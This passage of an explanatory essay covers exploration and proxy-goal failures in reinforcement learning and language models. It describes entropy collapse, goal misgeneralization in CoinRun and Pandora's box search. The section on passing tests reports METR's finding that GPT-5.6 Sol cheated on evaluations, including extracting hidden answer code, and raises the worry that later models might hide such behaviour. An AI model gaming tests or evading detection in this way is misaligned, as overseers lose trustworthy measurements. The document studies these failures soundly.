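Computer programs that learn by reinforcement can get stuck in a similar way, even when they have exact information about every option. Many of these programs hold a number $\theta(a)$ for each action *a* and turn these numbers into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

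$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

If each action has a fixed reward *r(a)*, the program's average reward is $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. A *policy gradient* method repeatedly changes each $\theta(a)$ in proportion to its effect on the average reward. Raising $\theta(a)$ makes *a* more likely and takes probability from the other actions in proportion to what they have, and the net effect is

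$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

The term in brackets is how much better the action is than the current average. The program multiplies this difference by the action's probability, so an action with a probability of 0.001 gets only a thousandth of the increase it would get from the difference alone.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions, which pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The program starts out choosing the worst action 94% of the time. We can work out the first change from the formula:

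| Action | Reward | Starting probability | Reward minus average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| Second best | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The program starts out five times as likely to choose the second-best action as the best one, so the second-best action gets more than four times the increase. As the program chooses the second-best action more often, the average reward approaches 0.9, and the best action's advantage over that average shrinks from 0.851 to about 0.1. The program needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. When Mei and colleagues swapped the two actions' starting probabilities, the program was close to the best policy after 100 updates.

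This program eventually finds the best action, because plain softmax policy gradient always converges on it when the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. But Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that in some tasks involving sequences of decisions, the number of updates needed can grow so fast with the size of the task that this guarantee is of little practical use.

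A program usually has to estimate the gradient from the actions it samples. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, found that estimating the gradient changes which methods are best. *Natural policy gradient* removes the factor that slows learning about rare actions, so it converges much faster with exact gradients. But with sampled actions, it has a nonzero chance of settling on any action, including the worst.

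When the natural method samples an action, it raises $\theta(a)$ by the step size times $r(a)/\pi(a)$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged for the other actions. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9, each starts with a probability of 0.5, and the step size is 1. If the program tries the worse action first, that action's $\theta$ rises by 1.8 and its probability rises to 86%. If the program tries it again, the probability rises to 95%. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives about a 39% chance that the program chooses the worse action first and at every later step. In that case, every reward it receives is accurate, but it never learns that the other action gives a reward of 1.

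*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) had already reported this kind of failure with two actions, and found that larger steps made learning settle faster but get stuck more often. The 2021 analysis proved a more general trade-off, assuming that rewards contain no noise. Without outside information about which action is best, any method whose shortfall shrinks faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, will sometimes fail to find it.

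Plain softmax policy gradient may stay with a poor action for a very long time, but in some settings it is guaranteed to leave that action eventually. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this guarantee for sampled actions and noisy rewards from small steps to steps of any constant size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended it to some programs whose actions share parameters.

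Designers can reduce the problem by rewarding variety. *Entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is zero when a program always chooses the same action and highest when it chooses all of them equally often. The 2020 analysis proved that adding $\tau$ times the entropy to the reward speeds up learning, but this bonus also changes which policy is best. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the three rewards above, the program would eventually choose the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%, for an average reward of 0.973 instead of 1. The bonus is also a crude form of exploration because it spreads choices without regard to which actions have the most uncertain rewards.

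### When progress leads the wrong way

All these programs can improve step by step if they keep trying the right action. In other problems, every route to the solution lowers the score before raising it. Researchers call such an objective *deceptive*.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied simulated robots navigating a maze. They used an evolutionary method, which copies the more successful robot controllers with small random changes. In the usual version, a controller scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. One maze had a dead end close to the goal, while the real route first led away from the goal. Controllers that had started along the real route therefore scored worse than those that drove into the dead end, and left few copies.

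The alternative, *novelty search*, ignored the distance to the goal. It rewarded a controller for finishing somewhere different from earlier controllers:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's final position and $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the *k* nearest final positions reached by other controllers in the current population and a stored archive. Once several robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there no longer earns a reward, so later robots have to finish elsewhere to earn one.

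In the hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. In an easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the search that rewarded progress needed about 56,000.

Novelty search worked well partly because walls limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and both novelty search and objective-based search rarely reached the goal. The researchers also measured novelty by final position, which suits a maze. If they had rewarded unusual wheel movements instead, a robot could have kept earning rewards by wobbling in place. Ignoring the objective is therefore a poor strategy when there are too many new things to try and most of them don't lead to anything useful.

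*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plays video games without using the score as its only guide to where to explore. The program groups similar screens together and stores the best way it has found to reach each group. It then repeatedly picks a stored screen, returns to it, and explores from there with random actions. Places that haven't yet led to any points stay stored, so the program can come back to them later.

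The researchers tested Go-Explore on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player must carry out long sequences of moves before scoring anything. It averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best for a learning program. With extra information about the game, such as the character's position and room, it averaged over 650,000. But this version returned to earlier screens by restoring a saved state of the game, which a firm can't do after spending a year on a failed product.

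### Fewer strategies after training language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The model generates several solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This can reduce the variety of what it produces. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families and found that entropy fell sharply early in training. Scores rose as it fell, closely following

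$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *R* is the score, *H* is the entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. When the entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts a maximum score of *b* − *a*. The models were using up variety to improve their scores, and most of the improvement was over once the variety had gone. The researchers trace the fall to updates that strengthen choices the model already favours, which is what the softmax gradient would lead us to expect. When they limited the strongest of those updates, entropy stayed higher and scores improved further.

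Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also teaches a model new strategies. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training, mainly versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. The trained models usually did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems.

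An invented example with two problems shows how both can be true. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both, since $1 - 0.95^{100}$ is over 99%, while the trained model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already produce.

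One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number without solving the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was correct too. By this standard, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the original on two recent sets of competition problems, at every number of attempts they tested. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were. Guessing also can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' results in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

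*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier training was too short and too narrow. The researchers trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, while taking measures to keep its entropy from collapsing. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed every time. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, success over many attempts still fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

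Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a strategy that the original model never produced in a few hundred attempts may just have been very rare. But a solution that appears once in a billion attempts is unavailable in practice, so training that makes it common adds something useful. Training can't reward a solution that never appears in its samples, so the model has to build that solution from parts that do appear, or carry over a skill from easier problems. Evidence from 2025 suggests that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model's existing strategies more likely, and that longer and more varied training can sometimes take the model beyond them. These studies used much smaller models than the leading systems of 2026, so the results may be different for those systems.

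Language models can also explore too little when they learn from results during a task. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a summary of past results. In many other runs, the models settled on one option early and never returned to the best one.

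Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The models left up to 55% of the options untried and kept choosing the best of those they had seen. Not knowing the right method doesn't fully explain this. When asked to follow a standard rule that favours rarely tried options, the largest model got 87% of its written calculations right. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the option with the best record so far 58% of the time and the one the rule recommended only 21% of the time.

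Further training with reinforcement learning made the Gemma models explore more. They also did much better when the researchers had them try every option once at the start. Once they had results from every option, the models usually chose well, so their main weakness was in collecting the evidence.

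## AI systems that learned to pursue a proxy

An AI system can try every option, keep accurate records and still pursue the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, this can happen in two ways. In *misspecification*, the designer chose the wrong reward function, such as the one that kept the bicycle program riding in circles. In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward function was right, but the system learned to pursue something else that earned just as much reward in training.

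Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a wrong reward function from goal misgeneralization by checking how the unwanted behaviour scores on the function used in training. The behaviour scores highly if the function is wrong but badly if the system has misgeneralized, so the designer can't fix misgeneralization by correcting the function.

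### Running past the coin

The main experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on many different levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

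The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice was a mistake only if the designer had wanted lines.

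In a game with keys and chests, an agent learned to treat collecting keys, a subgoal, as a goal. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

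Langosco and colleagues inferred these proxies from behaviour, and they acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than going right. To test this, they let the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The same test showed that two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The *actor* chose what to do, the *critic* estimated how much reward lay ahead, and training adjusted the actor according to those estimates. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to them. Rewarding the agent for coins had therefore trained the critic to predict reward near the wall, and those predictions had helped train the actor to go right.

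### Training on cases that separate the proxy from the goal

In CoinRun, when the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and placing it randomly more often helped further. In the maze, they varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, but the mouse still relied on location until that region was quite large. Going to the corner probably remained a good way to find cheese that had moved only a few squares, whereas running to the end of a level is a poor way to collect a coin halfway along it.

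In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed why rare counterexamples may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy. Suppose the best possible score on any level is at most 1, and the proxy leads the agent astray on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training rarely finds the very best behaviour, so suppose it stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with an agent that pursues only the proxy. This shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen, and in CoinRun, counterexamples in 2% of training levels were evidently enough to make a difference.

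Their remedy is to search for the levels where the agent does worst compared with what it could have achieved. This shortfall is its *regret*:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average score on level $\theta$ for an agent that behaves according to $\pi$. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is greatest on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so a program that selects levels for high regret will keep presenting those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also score within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of levels from the same range. Existing training methods only approximately minimize worst-case regret. In the team's experiments, these methods produced less misgeneralization than ordinary training but didn't eliminate it.

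The remedy requires a designer who can generate levels that separate the proxy from the goal and reward the agent correctly on them, so it can't repair a misspecified reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another approach, in which an agent learned to go for the coin after practising on the changed levels without reward information. That agent needed early access to the new conditions, which a designer may not have.

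An agent could also ask for help when conditions change. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun failure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) and let the agent consult an expert program whenever it was unsure. Asking for help improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked considerably better.

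To find out why, the researchers trained two more programs, this time on the test levels, to decide when the agent should consult the expert. One received the game screen as input and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It seemed to be responding to ledges, where coins often lay.

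This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin. If so, the agent couldn't consider going to the coin, because training had rewarded it for going right and had never required it to notice coins. In this way, a wrong criterion can also narrow the options an agent can consider.

### A small reward for the wrong state

When a reward function is wrong, even a small error can matter a great deal. It may seem that a little too much reward for a useful step towards the goal would do little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show otherwise with a model that has only three states:

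| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step |
| Instrumental | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal state |
| Terminal | *M* | Return to the common state |

The terminal state is what the designer wants, and the instrumental state is an unpleasant but necessary step towards it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and *M* is 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst strategy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which earns −1 per step.

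Now suppose that the proxy reward is correct except in the instrumental state, where it gives 5 points instead of −1.

| What the agent does | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | 5 | −1 |

The terminal state still pays 20 times as much as the instrumental one. But the agent can collect those 100 points only once every 102 steps on average, while it can collect 5 points at every step by staying where it is. The policy with the best proxy reward is therefore the one with the worst true reward. With a correct proxy reward in the other two states, staying wins whenever the proxy reward for the instrumental state is greater than

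$$\frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}$$

which is about 0.99 in this example, or less than 1% of the reward for the terminal state.

Marklund and colleagues are particularly interested in errors that come from confusing a state's reward with its *value*, which also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. They describe a proxy reward $\hat r$ that mixes the two as

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

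where *r* is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. The constants *c* and *k* only change the scale and the zero point. In the example, the instrumental state's value is 97 points higher than the common state's, because it is one step away from a large reward. A little over 2% of value in the mixture is then enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent will choose the worst policy if *M* is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

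This result holds only in environments where the large reward is hard to revisit and the agent can remain at the step before it. If the agent spent only 15 steps in the common state on average, the threshold would rise from 0.99 to 6.25, and a proxy reward of 5 would no longer trap it.

The agent also has to maximise its long-run average reward. If it discounted future rewards by 10% per step, staying would be worth 50 points and moving on at least 95, so it would move on. A patient agent that optimises well is therefore more vulnerable here than a short-sighted one. The theorem covers only this three-state model. The paper leaves a more general version to future work and says that real reward functions are unlikely to fit its definition of confusion exactly.

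### Would human feedback make this mistake?

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and designers use a program to find rewards that would explain their preferences. This method is based on the assumption that people judge each clip by the total reward within it. But people may prefer a clip that ends with the agent in an instrumental state, one that helps it reach its goal, because of what should happen next.

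Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging a clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

which is the reward collected so far plus the value of the final state. If the clips show single moves from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the program learns the value function in place of the reward function. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two. That helps less than it might seem, because in the three-state model a small amount of value is enough to cause trouble.

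There is some evidence that AI systems pursue learned proxies in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function based on human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, but it stayed at the top indefinitely, collecting learned reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step, so professionals might approve of it. An AI therapist rewarded each time a patient did this could repeat the exercise forever, since a cured patient would provide no more reward.

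Whether human feedback traps an agent at an instrumental state depends on what people are judging. If they rate each action against the best one available, staying at that state gets a poor rating, because moving on would have been better. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that using such ratings as rewards preserves the best policy if the ratings are exact, but agents did poorly in experiments with approximate ratings. It is plausible that people giving feedback sometimes confuse means with ends, but a game and a model of how people choose can't establish how often this happens when today's leading systems are trained.

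### Passing the test without doing the task

A test score is a proxy for the ability to do a task, and current models sometimes raise their scores by means other than doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

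METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve a result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended enormously on how METR scored such attempts:

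| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose that a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solving it four times, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure puts eight hours beyond the model's 50% horizon. In METR's data, discarding cheating attempts also left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

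METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. Counting it as a failure may therefore underestimate the model, while counting it as a success measures how well the model passes tests, when an employer would want to know how well it does the work.

The results also don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat. Its training may have rewarded passing tests by any means, which would be misspecification. Or it may have earned its rewards without cheating and still learned to aim at passing tests, because passing tests usually went with doing the task in training. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

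METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating could fall because models have stopped pursuing the proxy or because they hide it better, and METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release isn't enough to determine which. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

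### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

The agent that hoarded keys acquired its preference during training, but a language model can also get stuck on a subgoal in the middle of a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in four models from 2024, which managed a simulated investment fund. The researchers instructed each model to minimise carbon emissions from the companies in the fund, but to maximise profits first, until the fund had grown enough. Each model then had to notice that this phase was over, invest in low-emission companies and sell its high-emission shares.

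Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched away from pursuing profit almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of it, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, and they drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

The researchers tested whether the models were just losing track of long-past instructions. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the models' earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of responses replaced. They concluded that models tend to copy the pattern of their previous behaviour, but they call this evidence only suggestive. A model that copies random text can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

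In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, making emissions cuts the temporary subgoal and profit the final goal. The newer models consistently recognised when the subgoal had served its purpose. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on this recognition.

Many of the newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. After a 32-round emissions phase, most put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds. In a different simulation, where models ranked hospital patients by priority, most recovered fully from the same kind of handover.

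A model still pursuing low emissions would probably have bought more low-emission shares. These models bought the right shares but kept the old ones, which looks more like an incomplete switch than continued pursuit of the subgoal. Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. In a related test, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. But the prompt in the 32-round experiment included this statement, so the other models had been told about the option they neglected.

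### Reward as a goal or as a cause of habits

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. Some think that training by reward produces a system that wants reward and will pursue it by any available means. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues instead that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and that the trained system keeps those habits whether or not they would still earn reward.

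The policy gradient formula is compatible with the second view. It makes an action more likely when the action earns more than average, whether or not the agent has any concept of reward. The CoinRun agent also fits this view well, since it ran past the only thing that had ever earned it points. Its critic, the part that estimated future reward, gave the highest estimates in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through. This is evidence against the idea that the agent wanted reward and was mistaken about where to find it.

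"Habit" may be too weak a word for what the agent learned, because it could still get past unfamiliar obstacles on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish a memorised routine from the pursuit of a goal. Given a record $\tau$ of what an agent did, they compare

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \quad\text{with}\quad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

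The first sum is the probability of the record if the agent was pursuing some goal *R*, averaged over many possible goals. The second is the probability of the record if the agent was following some fixed rule *d*. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand.

On a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably walked to where its target used to be. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Still, it shows that reward can leave a system pursuing a goal of its own, rather than seeking reward or repeating a routine.

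Language models are harder to interpret because they can reason about tests and how people score them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. A simple habit like going right can't explain a search for weaknesses in an unfamiliar test.

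If training repeatedly reinforced whatever made an automatic checker accept an answer, a model might learn to look for ways to satisfy any checker. This could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in METR's tests. The model was no longer in training, so passing a task earned it no training reward. It may have been pursuing a passing result as a goal, or it may have expected a reward anyway.

Arike and colleagues asked their models to state their goals at the end of each run, and the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. This doesn't settle whether the models had adopted a different goal, because a model that copies the pattern of its earlier actions could also base its answer on them. The researchers make no claims about the models' internal states.

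Researchers could tell a model that its score will depend on a person's review of its work, not on the automatic tests. A model that pursues reward should then ignore the tests and try to impress the reviewer, by honest or dishonest means, while a model with a habit of satisfying checkers should keep exploiting the tests. The result would be less clear if the model didn't believe what it was told.

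Whether a model cheats because it wants reward or out of habit would affect what developers should do. A model that wants reward may behave well as soon as it believes cheating won't be rewarded, then cheat again when it thinks nobody will notice. Better scoring alone wouldn't immediately change a model with a cheating habit, because further training would have to weaken the habit first.

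## When a wider search pays for itself

Even an agent that judges every option by its true goal has to decide how many options to examine. The language learner could look into evening classes, private tutors and exchange partners until she was sure she had found the best way to learn Spanish, but every enquiry takes time. Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough. Economists have since worked out where to set that threshold, at least for an agent that knows which options remain and what they might be worth.

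### The reservation value

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), a woman called Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. For each box, she knows how likely each prize size is and what it costs to open the box. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found.

Suppose she already has a payoff of *y*, and one box remains, with an unknown payoff *X* and an opening cost of *c*. If she opens the box, she can still fall back on *y*. She therefore gains *X* − *y* when the new payoff is higher and nothing when it is lower. After paying the cost, her expected gain is

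$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-y,\,0)] - c$$

The more she already has, the less she can expect to gain. The *reservation value*, *z*, is the payoff in hand at which opening the box only just pays for itself:

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(X-z,\,0)]$$

She should open the box if *y* is below *z* and stop if *y* is above it.

For example, suppose a familiar method is worth 60 and an untried one is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The untried method has a 40% chance of being better, and when it is better, it beats the familiar one by 20 on average. One more look therefore gains 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it pays if it costs less than 8. For any payoff *y* between 0 and 100, the expected gain is $(100-y)^2/200$, which makes the reservation value

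$$z = 100 - \sqrt{200c}$$

At a cost of 2, *z* is 80, so someone with a method worth 60 should examine another, even though the average untried method is worth only 50.

If there are plenty of untried methods, she should continue until she finds one worth at least 80. One method in five is that good, so she will need to try five on average, at a total cost of 10. The method she ends up with will be worth 90 on average, or 80 after costs. Most of the benefit comes from the first few alternatives. She can expect 66 after costs with one untried method available, 70.1 with two, and 79.3 with ten.

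*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) helps explain why the rule works by capping each prize at its box's reservation value, so that a prize of 95 in a box with a *z* of 80 counts as 80. By the definition of *z*, the part of the prize above 80 is worth, on average, what it costs to open the box. Someone who always keeps a prize above 80 therefore recovers the cost from that excess and can treat the capped prizes as free. No search method can do better on average than collecting the highest capped prize, and Pandora's rule achieves this.

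### Which option to examine first

When the boxes differ, Pandora should open them from highest to lowest reservation value and stop when she has a prize larger than the reservation value of every closed box. This can mean starting with an option that looks worse. Weitzman gives the example of a firm considering two technologies for making the same product more cheaply. It can research both but will use only one, and it discounts future money at 10% per period.

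| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Research time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Value if the firm researches only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The firm does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3) than with alpha (55.9), even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and pays more on average. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still try alpha. A firm that starts with alpha and gets 100 won't find omega worth researching, so it loses its chance of 240. Making omega more likely to fail would lower its reservation value, but making a poor result even poorer wouldn't, because the firm can always reject it.

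The ranking holds only if the firm can research a second technology after the first. If it could research only one, it should choose alpha. The rule also assumes that opening one box gives no information about another. But a learner who enjoys talking with her colleague also finds out something about conversation classes, which is an extra reason to try the colleague first. Weitzman acknowledges that his simple rule does not work in such cases.

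Ranking options by a single number each can also fail when the searcher may choose an option without examining it, as when someone rents a flat unseen. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) cites an example with three boxes, each standing for an option. The best plan is to open one particular box first and let its contents determine the order of the other two. Giving each box a single number can't express a plan like that.

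### Spread, stakes and repeated use

A wider search is most valuable when the untried options vary a lot. In the following cases, the untried methods are always worth 50 on average and the familiar one is worth 60, but the expected gain from one look ranges from nothing to over 20:

| Range of the untried methods | Expected gain from one look |
|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 0 |
| 20 to 80 | 3.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 8 |
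| −50 to 150 | 20.3 |

Spread in the options' values helps because the searcher can discard the bad options after examining them. If she can learn a method's value only by living with the results, she bears the loss from a method worth −50 before she can reject it, and she has to subtract that loss from what she gains by searching.

Higher stakes help in an obvious way. If every payoff is ten times as large and the cost of looking stays the same, the gain from one look rises from 8 to 80. Using a method repeatedly has a similar effect, because the searcher pays for the look once and benefits every time. Suppose that looking costs 40, untried methods range from 0 to 100 per use, and a method is worth the same each time she uses it:

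| Times she will use the method | Cost of the look per use | Reservation value per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 60 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 90 |

If her familiar method is worth 60, she shouldn't look for a better one to use only once, but she should if she will use it 20 times. Fixation therefore tends to do more harm when a method is used often. Someone who never considers a better way to boil an egg on holiday loses very little. The language learner studies Spanish every evening for years, so trying one conversation with her colleague would take little effort compared with what she might gain.

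### The value of more thought

An agent may also need to think before it knows what an option is worth. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied much the same reasoning to thought itself in 1991. They proposed that a program should treat a computation as an action, and perform it only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth the time. This is the *value of computation*:

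$$\text{VOC}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_m(a)\big] - \max_a Q(a) - \text{cost}(m)$$

*Q(a)* is the current estimate of how good action *a* is, and $Q_m(a)$ is the estimate after computation *m*.

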